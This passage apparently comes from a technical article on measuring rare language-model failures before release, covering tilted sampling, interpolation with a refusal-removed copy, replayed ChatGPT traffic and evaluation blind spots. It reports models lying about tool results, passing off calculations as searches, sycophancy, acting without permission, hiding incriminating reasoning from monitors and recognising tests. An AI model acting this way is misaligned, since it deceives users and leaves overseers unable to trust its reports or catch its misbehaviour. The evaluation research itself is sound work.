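With a bias of 0.1, the chain has an 87% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score from 2.26 to 0.91. After enough steps, it visits each output y in proportion to P(y) × e^(bφ(y)), where P(y) is the output's probability under the model, b is the bias and φ(y) is the score. Weighting each output by e^(−bφ(y)) recovers the model's probabilities up to a constant, which the researchers estimate from the overlap between chains with neighbouring biases.

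The test model was TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. The main experiment used 100-token outputs from a single prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. The two scores were a standard index of how hard a text is to read and the logarithm of the output's probability. For comparison, the researchers drew about 4 million outputs directly, using roughly the same number of generated tokens.

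In a July 2026 talk, Dorman and colleagues reported a 10^8 improvement over direct sampling. They had estimated probabilities as low as 10^−14 from about a million samples, while a million direct samples reach only about 10^−6. The 10^8 figure is the ratio of the smallest probabilities the two methods can estimate. It doesn't measure accuracy, and direct sampling could not check a probability of 10^−14. In the paper, the researchers checked their estimates by comparing results from the full chains with results from the first half of each chain. In parts of the tail, the two differed by almost as much as the estimate itself, so the researchers consider those values likely to be right only to an order of magnitude.

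The researchers give 96% intervals, which they obtained by resampling whole chains and recalculating the estimate 100 times. These intervals reflect disagreement between chains, so they do not account for any type of output that no chain finds. The researchers advise care in reading them as true 96% intervals. Chains with a strong bias often became stuck on one extreme output.

Dorman and colleagues also warn that the method fails on a yes-or-no property, because the tilt moves gradually through intermediate scores and such a property has none. For safety tests, they suggest using a stand-in, such as a count of words that tend to appear in unsafe replies, and they leave testing a safety measure on a larger model to future work. The method doesn't require the model's weights, but the tester must be able to make the model continue a partly written reply.

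### Measuring a version that fails often

Developers often have a less safe copy of a model, such as one from before its safety training. Pernice and Aranguri, in a 2026 forum report, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, measure how often blends of the two models fail and extrapolate to the safe one. They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy whose makers had removed the internal direction responsible for refusals. At every token, each model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the blend uses

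α × (safe model's logits) + (1 − α) × (unsafe model's logits)

Setting α = 1 gives the original model, and α = 0 gives the unsafe copy. Once the compliance rate for a given harmful request was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α rose.

The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, sampling ten outputs at each step, until the model complies at least half the time. It then moves back up, sampling 13 to 100 outputs per step, and stops at the first step without a compliant output. Finally, it fits the line and extends it to α = 1. If the model complies 30%, 10%, 3% and 1% of the time at α = 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, the rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 per step. Continuing that trend for five more steps, to α = 1, gives an estimated rate of about 3 in 100,000.

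The 30-fold saving applies to a sorting task. Pernice and Aranguri took the requests from HarmBench, a public set, that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They then tested how well each method separated requests with at least one compliant reply in 100,000 outputs from those with none. Their method sorted the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many outputs. They did not report how far the estimated rates were from the true ones.

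Sorting is easier than estimating. With 100 outputs per step, the 1% in the example comes from a single compliant reply, and sampling noise alone gives the final estimate an error of roughly a factor of ten. The stopping rule also biases estimates upwards. A step with a true rate of 0.3% has a 26% chance of showing at least one compliant reply, and when it does, the line uses a rate of at least 1% for that step. For a release decision, overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it.

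Pernice and Aranguri also found that their method beat importance sampling, but they used the unsafe copy as the proposal distribution without adjusting it. Angell and colleagues adjusted theirs to stay close to the target model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

They acknowledge that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line they observed may not hold elsewhere. They give no confidence interval. A developer could calculate one for the fitted line, but it would be valid only if the line stayed straight all the way to α = 1.

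They also propose applying the method to the failure rate of a whole test instead of a single request, but the line is likely to bend in that case. Suppose the blend complies with each request 30% of the time at α = 0.5. For 99% of requests, the rate then falls tenfold with every 0.1 increase in α, and for the other 1% it falls tenfold with every 0.25. A line through the average rates at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 predicts 4 failures per million outputs at α = 1. The true figure is 33, nearly all from that 1% of requests, which barely affected the average at the values of α the developer measured.

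### A failure with a narrow trigger

These methods performed best on behaviours that shade gradually from common to rare. Reply length, for example, can take any intermediate value, and removing refusals weakens what makes compliance rare. Even for these behaviours, the pattern can change as outputs become rarer. When Dorman and colleagues pushed their model towards text that is hard to read, many of the most extreme outputs were one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than complex prose, which would have been hard to predict from moderately difficult stories.

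An update can add a failure that has no milder form. Suppose the updated assistant in the running example gives a wrong dose whenever a message contains a particular product code, which appears in 1 in 50,000 messages. The failure rate is then 2 in 100,000, or 200 harmful replies a day, twice the limit.

- A forecast from 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no message with the code. The ten highest scores then come from other kinds of failure, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts might be the 1.7% of the earlier example. There is an 86% chance that those 100,000 contain a prompt that fails every time.
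- Level splitting moves towards prompts whose neighbours are already slightly worse than average. A code with one wrong digit gets a perfectly normal reply, so nothing leads the search to the right one.
- A chain of outputs to a fixed prompt without the code cannot show the failure, however long it runs.
- Interpolation depends on where the unsafe copy came from. A copy of the previous version doesn't have the fault, so this failure becomes more common towards α = 1 while the fitted line falls. A copy of the updated version may have the fault at every α, but a rate of 2 in 100,000 is invisible among ordinary failures of 1% or more.

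In each case, repeated runs could give very similar results and still miss the new failure, as can happen when an importance-sampling proposal misses one form of a behaviour.

### Checking a forecast on held-out data

The best available check is to forecast something the developer can measure directly, then measure it. Anthropic's researchers did this by dividing their prompts into separate groups, forecasting from the small ones and comparing the results with the large ones. With interpolation, a developer can also fit the line up to α = 0.75, predict the rate at 0.85 and check the prediction against a large sample there. With level splitting or tilted chains, they can compare the estimate for a milder event with a direct count.

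Repeating the check many times gives an informal error range. If 95 of 100 forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 were within a factor of 30, a developer could reasonably attach that factor to the next forecast of the same kind. However, 100 separate checks would use about 10 million prompts. Anthropic's researchers had 100,000 prompts per substance, so their longest forecasts allowed only one check for each substance and model. The range also applies only to the version on which it was measured, since an update can change the tail.

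Held-out data can reveal a narrow trigger only if it contains the trigger. In the product code example, 100,000 held-out prompts have an 86% chance of including the code, and a 95% chance requires about 150,000. Directly ruling out a rate of 2 in 100,000 takes the same number of clean outputs, so the check needs as many samples as the test that the forecast was supposed to replace.

The forecast is again an assumption beyond the size of the held-out set. Anthropic's researchers expect their line to continue to billions of prompts, but their experiments stopped at 500,000. The assistant in the running example handles 20 times that many turns in a day.

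A high forecast is useful even without a confidence statement, because the developer can follow it up. If the forecast from 1,000 prompts is that the worst of 100,000 will fail 1.7% of the time, the developer can sample more prompts like the riskiest ten and check whether the failures appear. A low forecast offers no similar check, so it cannot replace a clean sample.

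## How well replayed conversations predict rates after release

A sample in which the behaviour never appears sets an upper limit on its rate only for the prompts and conditions tested. After release, users send different prompts and the model runs in different software, so the real rate can differ from the measured one no matter how many outputs the developer sampled. Williams and colleagues measured this difference for several ChatGPT releases, using a method they call deployment simulation. They replayed old conversations with the new model, forecast its failure rates from the results, and checked the forecasts against real traffic.

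### The procedure

1. The updated version writes a new reply to randomly chosen user messages from the previous version's recent traffic, in software as close to the real product as possible.
2. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the developer adds any it finds to the list.
3. The developer fixes a grader for each listed behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
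4. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the updated version's real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations collected between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were disallowed or harmful content and the rest were mostly forms of deception. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

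The forecasts exclude ChatGPT business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to share their data. The replay also replaces only one reply in each conversation, so the earlier replies still come from the previous model version. Simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

### Direction and size of the changes

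For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of adversarial prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Over three updates, that gave 27 changes in rate, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the adversarial prompts predicted seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the adversarial prompts nine, so neither did much better than guessing.

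Five of the large changes were predicted correctly by the replay but not by the adversarial prompts, and none were predicted correctly by the adversarial prompts alone. If the changes were independent, a five-to-none split would give a p-value of 3.1%. But three of the five were in the extremism category, where the models' adversarial scores tied because no model failed on any prompt.

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in three releases), the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and realised rates was 0.91. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, so a high correlation is easy to get. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both methods had a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

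The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
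| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would predict rates after release better than the previous version's rates did. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases they later counted, which gives common behaviours the most weight. The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Its much worse score on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its much better score on lying about tools, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

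The replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Dividing the behaviours this way favours the replay, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least that factor for every behaviour in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

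The other registered hypothesis was that the replay would predict rates after release more accurately than estimates from the adversarial prompts. The p-values for both comparisons changed as the researchers revised their work.

| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after improving the replay, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
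| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues corrected two errors after the outcomes were known, so they say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The other error was in the estimates from adversarial prompts, and fixing it made them more accurate. The researchers also compared the replay with a weak alternative, since they converted each adversarial score into a rate using a line fitted to only three earlier models.

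### The calculator-hacking forecast

Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off browser calculations as web searches, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 implied that the rate would fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Sampling error cannot explain why the replay underestimated the real rate. The replay used about 200,000 of GPT-5.2's conversations, so its estimate of 1.7 in 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. The 95% upper bound from three cases is 3.9 in 100,000, or about eight cases in a sample of that size, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

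To find the cause, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each behaviour:

- A is GPT-5.4's rate in real use.
- B is its rate when it replays conversations from its own traffic.
- C is its rate when it replays conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast.

The total error then splits into two factors:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A/B compares the same model on conversations from the same source, so apart from sampling noise any difference comes from the replay environment. In B/C, the model and the environment are the same, so the difference comes from a change in what users ask. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

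The environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since corrected this.

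### Why more turns would not help

Replaying more turns brings the estimate closer to C, but the developer wants to know A. Suppose the replay in the running example shows a behaviour at an eighth of its real rate. The upper limit from 299,572 clean turns is then 8 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 800 harmful replies a day. If the developer knew the factor, they could compensate by replaying eight times as many turns. But they cannot know it for a behaviour that the update has just introduced, and if the replay environment prevents the behaviour, no number of turns is enough.

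Changes in traffic cause the same difficulty. The GPT-5.2 conversations came from December and January, while the GPT-5.4 measurements came from 12 to 26 March. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better. That would not help with kinds of use that begin after the release.

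### Comparing one replay with another

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, describes the method as experimental and says its estimates sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations made the grader report fabricated facts where there were none, and that this might affect the two versions differently.

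For the next release, OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.5's traffic with both GPT-5.5 and the updated version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the two replays (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). If the replay environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct.

GPT-5.4's rates can be forecast by multiplying GPT-5.2's real rates by the ratio of the two versions' replay estimates. Compared with using the GPT-5.4 replay alone, this correction improves the forecast for four of the nine kinds of disallowed content, worsens it for four and leaves one unchanged, so the distortion from replay evidently differs between versions. For harassment, the replay estimated 37.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is 54, which is much closer than 36.5 but still misses the increase.

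OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real rates, a check that a developer can make before releasing the next version. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To judge whether such errors could be noise, OpenAI calculated within what factor of each other the two measurements would fall 90% of the time if the true rates were equal. With 200,000 turns in each sample, that factor is 2 for a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns, but only about 1.2 for one that occurs in 100 of every 100,000. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with noise, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

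The GPT-5.6 replay contained no calculator hacking. This is encouraging only if the improved environment can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it. OpenAI reported a statistically significant increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and three significant decreases. It tested each behaviour at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so with about 20 behaviours, about two would be expected to appear significant by chance even if no rates had changed. It had also changed the replay so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic. A developer who keeps improving the method may therefore never learn how accurate the current version is, unless they also rerun the old one.

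### Agents and simulated tools

An agent's work is harder to replay because each step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developer is testing for. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

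The researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge. In the tests for the next release, GPT-5.6 Sol was both the replayed model and the judge, and it picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

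Realistic continuations could still show misbehaviour at the wrong rate. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions checks this more directly, and OpenAI reports that the resulting rates were only just within the error bars of the real ones.

Severe misbehaviour is also so rare that detecting a change takes a large sample. OpenAI's monitor gives a severity of 3 to actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It found a rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 sessions from each model would contain only about 12 such cases per model. If the rate had doubled between models, the two samples would contain about 36 cases in total, fewer than the 54 needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

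The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6, some of the fall in flags could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour rather than Astra behaving better.

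### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Researchers outside the company have no access to its traffic. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

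Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. For six behaviours linked to tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that Sheahan and Carroll report for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so the two averages presumably treat very low counts differently. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

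Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's written reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0, and accuracy fell most on whether the model had concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. WildChat results might therefore predict serious misbehaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary, common failures could instead largely determine both rankings. In that case, neither ranking would show much about rare failures.

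### How rare a behaviour the replay can detect

OpenAI gives a floor of 1 in 200,000 messages for the method, which matches the sample size. At that rate, 200,000 turns contain one case on average, but there is a 37% chance that they contain none. The floor is therefore the lowest rate at which a case is likely to appear, but a replay that finds no cases can't reliably rule that rate out. If 200,000 turns contain no cases, the lowest rate that can be ruled out with 95% confidence is 1.5 in 100,000, three times the floor.

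The registered threshold for new types of misbehaviour is 2.86 in 100,000, almost six times the stated floor, because an audit has to discover these types and is assumed to need 10 cases to do so. The threshold also relies on 700,000 turns of GPT-5.4's real traffic, collected after release. For a replay of 200,000 turns before release, the same rule gives a threshold of 10 in 100,000, or 1,000 harmful replies a day in the running example.

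An audit may fail to recognise a new behaviour even with 10 cases of it. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on serious cases after removing the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at severity 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at severity 3, the level that OpenAI's staff mainly review.

All these limits apply to rates in the replay. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, its real rate of 35.2 in 100,000 would have been 70 times the stated floor and well above the threshold for discovery. But the replay produced only about three cases, too few to expect the audit to find it before release.

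## Why rare regressions pass pre-release comparison

A pre-release comparison can catch a regression only if some of the test outputs show it and the grader flags them. The expected number of detected cases is

outputs × behaviour rate on the test prompts × grader sensitivity

If any of the three factors is too small, their product can fall below one, and the developer will most likely see nothing. Suppose an update to the assistant in the running example introduces a harmful behaviour in 1 of every 100,000 turns of real use.

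| Test | Outputs | Rate on the test prompts | Sensitivity | Expected detections | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and representative | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 2.4 | 9% |
| Small sample | 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 0.024 | 98% |
| Prompts that rarely trigger the behaviour | 300,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 80% | 0.3 | 74% |
| Grader that misses most cases | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.3 | 74% |

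The developer sees the same zero in every row and can't tell from it which factor was too small. A larger sample can make up for a low rate or a weak grader, but not for a rate or sensitivity of zero. Detecting one or two failures may not be enough. If the previous version never fails, the comparison needs five detected failures to raise an alarm, and with 2.4 expected, that happens only about 10% of the time.

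### Too few cases to see a change

The rate of extremist content in ChatGPT rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.1, and from 0.8 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. At the running example's traffic, these rises would be from 10 to 200 cases a day and from 80 to 460. Williams and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.0% each time on OpenAI's selected adversarial prompts.

If every version gets a perfect score on a test, the test cannot show which version is worse, and developers should treat the comparison as uninformative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company built a new test set because models had come close to the best possible score on an older one. The new set had the same problem for extremism.

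The rates in real traffic are also based on few cases. If one reply was graded per conversation, the study's samples (700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each earlier model) would contain about four cases for GPT-5.1, one or two for GPT-5.2 and 32 for GPT-5.4. One case in 200,000 replies is a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so GPT-5's rate of 0.1 per 100,000 presumably comes from a larger number of replies, though even a million replies would contain only one case at that rate.

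At those sample sizes, four cases against none gives a p-value of 1/16, which would not establish the rise to GPT-5.1. The evidence for the rise to GPT-5.4 is stronger, because a split at least as uneven as two cases in 200,000 and 32 in 700,000 would occur about 1% of the time if the rate had not changed.

If the published rates are correct, a developer would need about 400,000 turns from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise to GPT-5.1, and about 250,000 for the rise to GPT-5.4. Replaying old conversations predicted both rises, but with around 200,000 turns, the estimated increases (from 0.7 to 1.3 and from 0.8 to 1.3) each correspond to about one case before and two after, which is too little evidence to block a release.

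Other comparisons are smaller still. If a behaviour never appeared in the 54,000 simulated coding tasks that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, the company could rule out only rates above about 1 in 18,000. Chishti and colleagues designed checks for companies that build on other developers' models and tried them out on 25 prompts, running each three to five times. This was enough to find common faults, such as explanations added to answers that should have contained only code. But even if every run had passed, up to 11% of similar prompts could still fail every time. They call the trial exploratory and list the number of runs needed as an open question.

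### A rise that looked small

OpenAI noticed some of GPT-5.1's regressions before release. The system card reports "light regressions" in the Thinking model for harassment, hateful language and sexual content. Williams and colleagues later published the partly recalculated scores on the selected prompts, along with the rates in real use.

| Content | Failures on selected prompts, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Cases per 100,000 real turns, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 |
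|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.7% to 15.9% | 11.4 to 38.0 |
| Harassment | 24.1% to 29.4% | 32.0 to 70.4 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% to 6.6% | 69.4 to 53.0 |

Failures involving hate rose by a factor of 1.4 on the selected prompts and 3.3 in real use. OpenAI had warned in the system card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. Changes in those rates evidently do not represent it either, so a small rise on difficult prompts is a reason to measure the change on representative prompts before concluding that it is small.

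OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares the results. It says these measurements had wide error bars because the tests were small and the harmful replies extremely rare. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant appeared worse than the most recent version on both the difficult prompts and the A/B tests, but the difference in the A/B tests had low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model, noting that it still did better than an earlier version from August, and continued to measure after launch.

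Releasing a model on such evidence has the same weakness as the no-detected-harm rule. An upper confidence bound on the increase would have been more useful than calling the increase low-confidence, because it would have shown readers how large an increase the test could not rule out.

### Behaviour that nobody graded

OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 GPT-4o update because it did not measure the behaviour, not because its tests lacked statistical power. The sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it after two days of user feedback and internal monitoring. Grading a few hundred outputs for it would probably have revealed it. For example, about 160 outputs from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 10% to 20%.

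OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but no evaluation used in release decisions tracked sycophancy. The sensitivity in the formula was therefore close to zero, and testing more outputs would not have helped.

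The A/B test also looked good, since the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a reward signal when training the update. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. The fault may therefore have raised the score meant to detect problems, and a larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

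Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a release because of the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). In 2025, the company had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The cancellation shows that a developer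 can stop a regression it looks for and takes seriously, but it gives little indication of whether the same tests would detect a rare or unfamiliar one.

Developers can also miss a behaviour because nobody thought to test for it. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 without an obvious drop in any evaluation score. OpenAI measured the rise only after complaints that the model was overfamiliar led to an investigation, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked for it to be included.

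This regression was harmless, and a simple test could have found it. A developer can compare how many outputs from each version contain each word, without using a grader. Testing so many words requires a strict threshold. With 50,000 words and equal samples, a word that never appears in the previous version's outputs should be flagged only if it appears in at least 20 of the updated version's, to keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. The prompts also have to include the product's optional settings. Two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from the Nerdy personality, so a test without it would have measured only about a third of the overall rate.

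### Prompts that look like tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate on test prompts will be lower than in real use. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify each as real traffic or an evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its work would be overseen or judged.

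| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

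Across the traditional evaluations, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in real traffic were conversations where users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

This shows that a model can tell the two kinds of transcript apart when asked, but not that GPT-5.2 had noticed the test while answering or would have answered differently in real use. The detector recognised nearly all of the roughly 1,000 AIME runs, but none of those runs contained reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation. A model also has little reason to solve a mathematics problem differently because it comes from an exam.

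The tests for scheming are more concerning. A monitor rated from 0 to 4 how strongly awareness of an evaluation had influenced the model's decisions. The average was 1.14 in these tests and 0.0006 in real traffic, mostly because GPT-5.2 mentioned an evaluation about 1,500 times as often in the tests. The ratings are also a model's interpretation of written reasoning and don't measure changes in behaviour. To measure the effect directly, a developer would send the same requests with and without the features that reveal the test, then compare the behaviour rates.

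If a model always behaved well when it recognised a test, and recognised 99% of test prompts, only 3,000 of 300,000 test outputs could reveal a failure. An update could also appear safer just because it recognised tests better. If the share of test prompts recognised rose from 50% to 90%, the failure rate on the tests would fall to a fifth of its previous level without any improvement in real use.

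A developer should suspect this if the failure rate drops on constructed tests but not on replayed conversations. The detector classified replayed and real traffic as evaluations about equally often, so replay avoids most of the obvious cues that a conversation is a test. Replay can still give inaccurate estimates for other reasons, as it did in the forecast for calculator hacking.

### Faults outside the model

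Some regressions begin in the systems that run a model, after testing has finished. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to faulty request routing, a server misconfiguration that corrupted some outputs, and a compiler bug. Comparing an old model with a new one would not have found these faults, because they came from the serving systems rather than from updates to the models.

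The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's account. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one request misrouted. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from 5 August to 4 September and credits users' reports with helping to find the problems.

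Such a fault is hard to detect in overall figures while it affects few requests. Suppose it raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.03%, and a test needs about 1.2 million requests from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it affects 16% of requests, about 3,900 from each period are enough. A developer who tests each group of servers separately needs only about 220 requests each from the faulty group and a healthy one, however little traffic the faulty group handles.

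The evaluations also have to be sensitive to the fault. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer will not count a mistake the model later corrects. Privacy controls also made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations users complained about. InfoQ reports that Anthropic planned to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them in more places.

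Changes to a product can cause regressions even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes from March and April 2026. They count as updates because a version here means the whole system that answers the user. However, they affected the quality of the work, not a rare harmful behaviour.

- Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, so the problem was a poor trade-off and not a missed regression. It reversed the change after users complained.
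- A change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, instead cleared it on every later turn. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. A test that never leaves a session idle for an hour has no chance of triggering it, however often the developer runs it.
- A new instruction limited the length of Claude's replies. Several weeks of testing showed no regression, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after release.

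Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Comparing results by product setting and session type would have made the separate causes easier to see. Anthropic promised broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also said more staff would use exactly the same build as the public.

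### Releasing to a small share of users first

In a staged release, the developer gives the updated version to a small random share of users and expands it only if the results are good. The prompts come from current users and the software is the real product, which removes two weaknesses of pre-release tests. In the running example, 1% of traffic is 100,000 turns a day, so the 299,572 clean turns needed to establish the limit of 1 in 100,000 take three days to collect.

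The drawback is that any harmful replies reach real people. A version exactly at the limit would produce about three harmful replies during those three days. If the developer collects the turns faster from a larger share of users, the expected number stays the same, but any delay in responding does more harm. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI monitored the full release for two days before acting, and the rollback took about another day.

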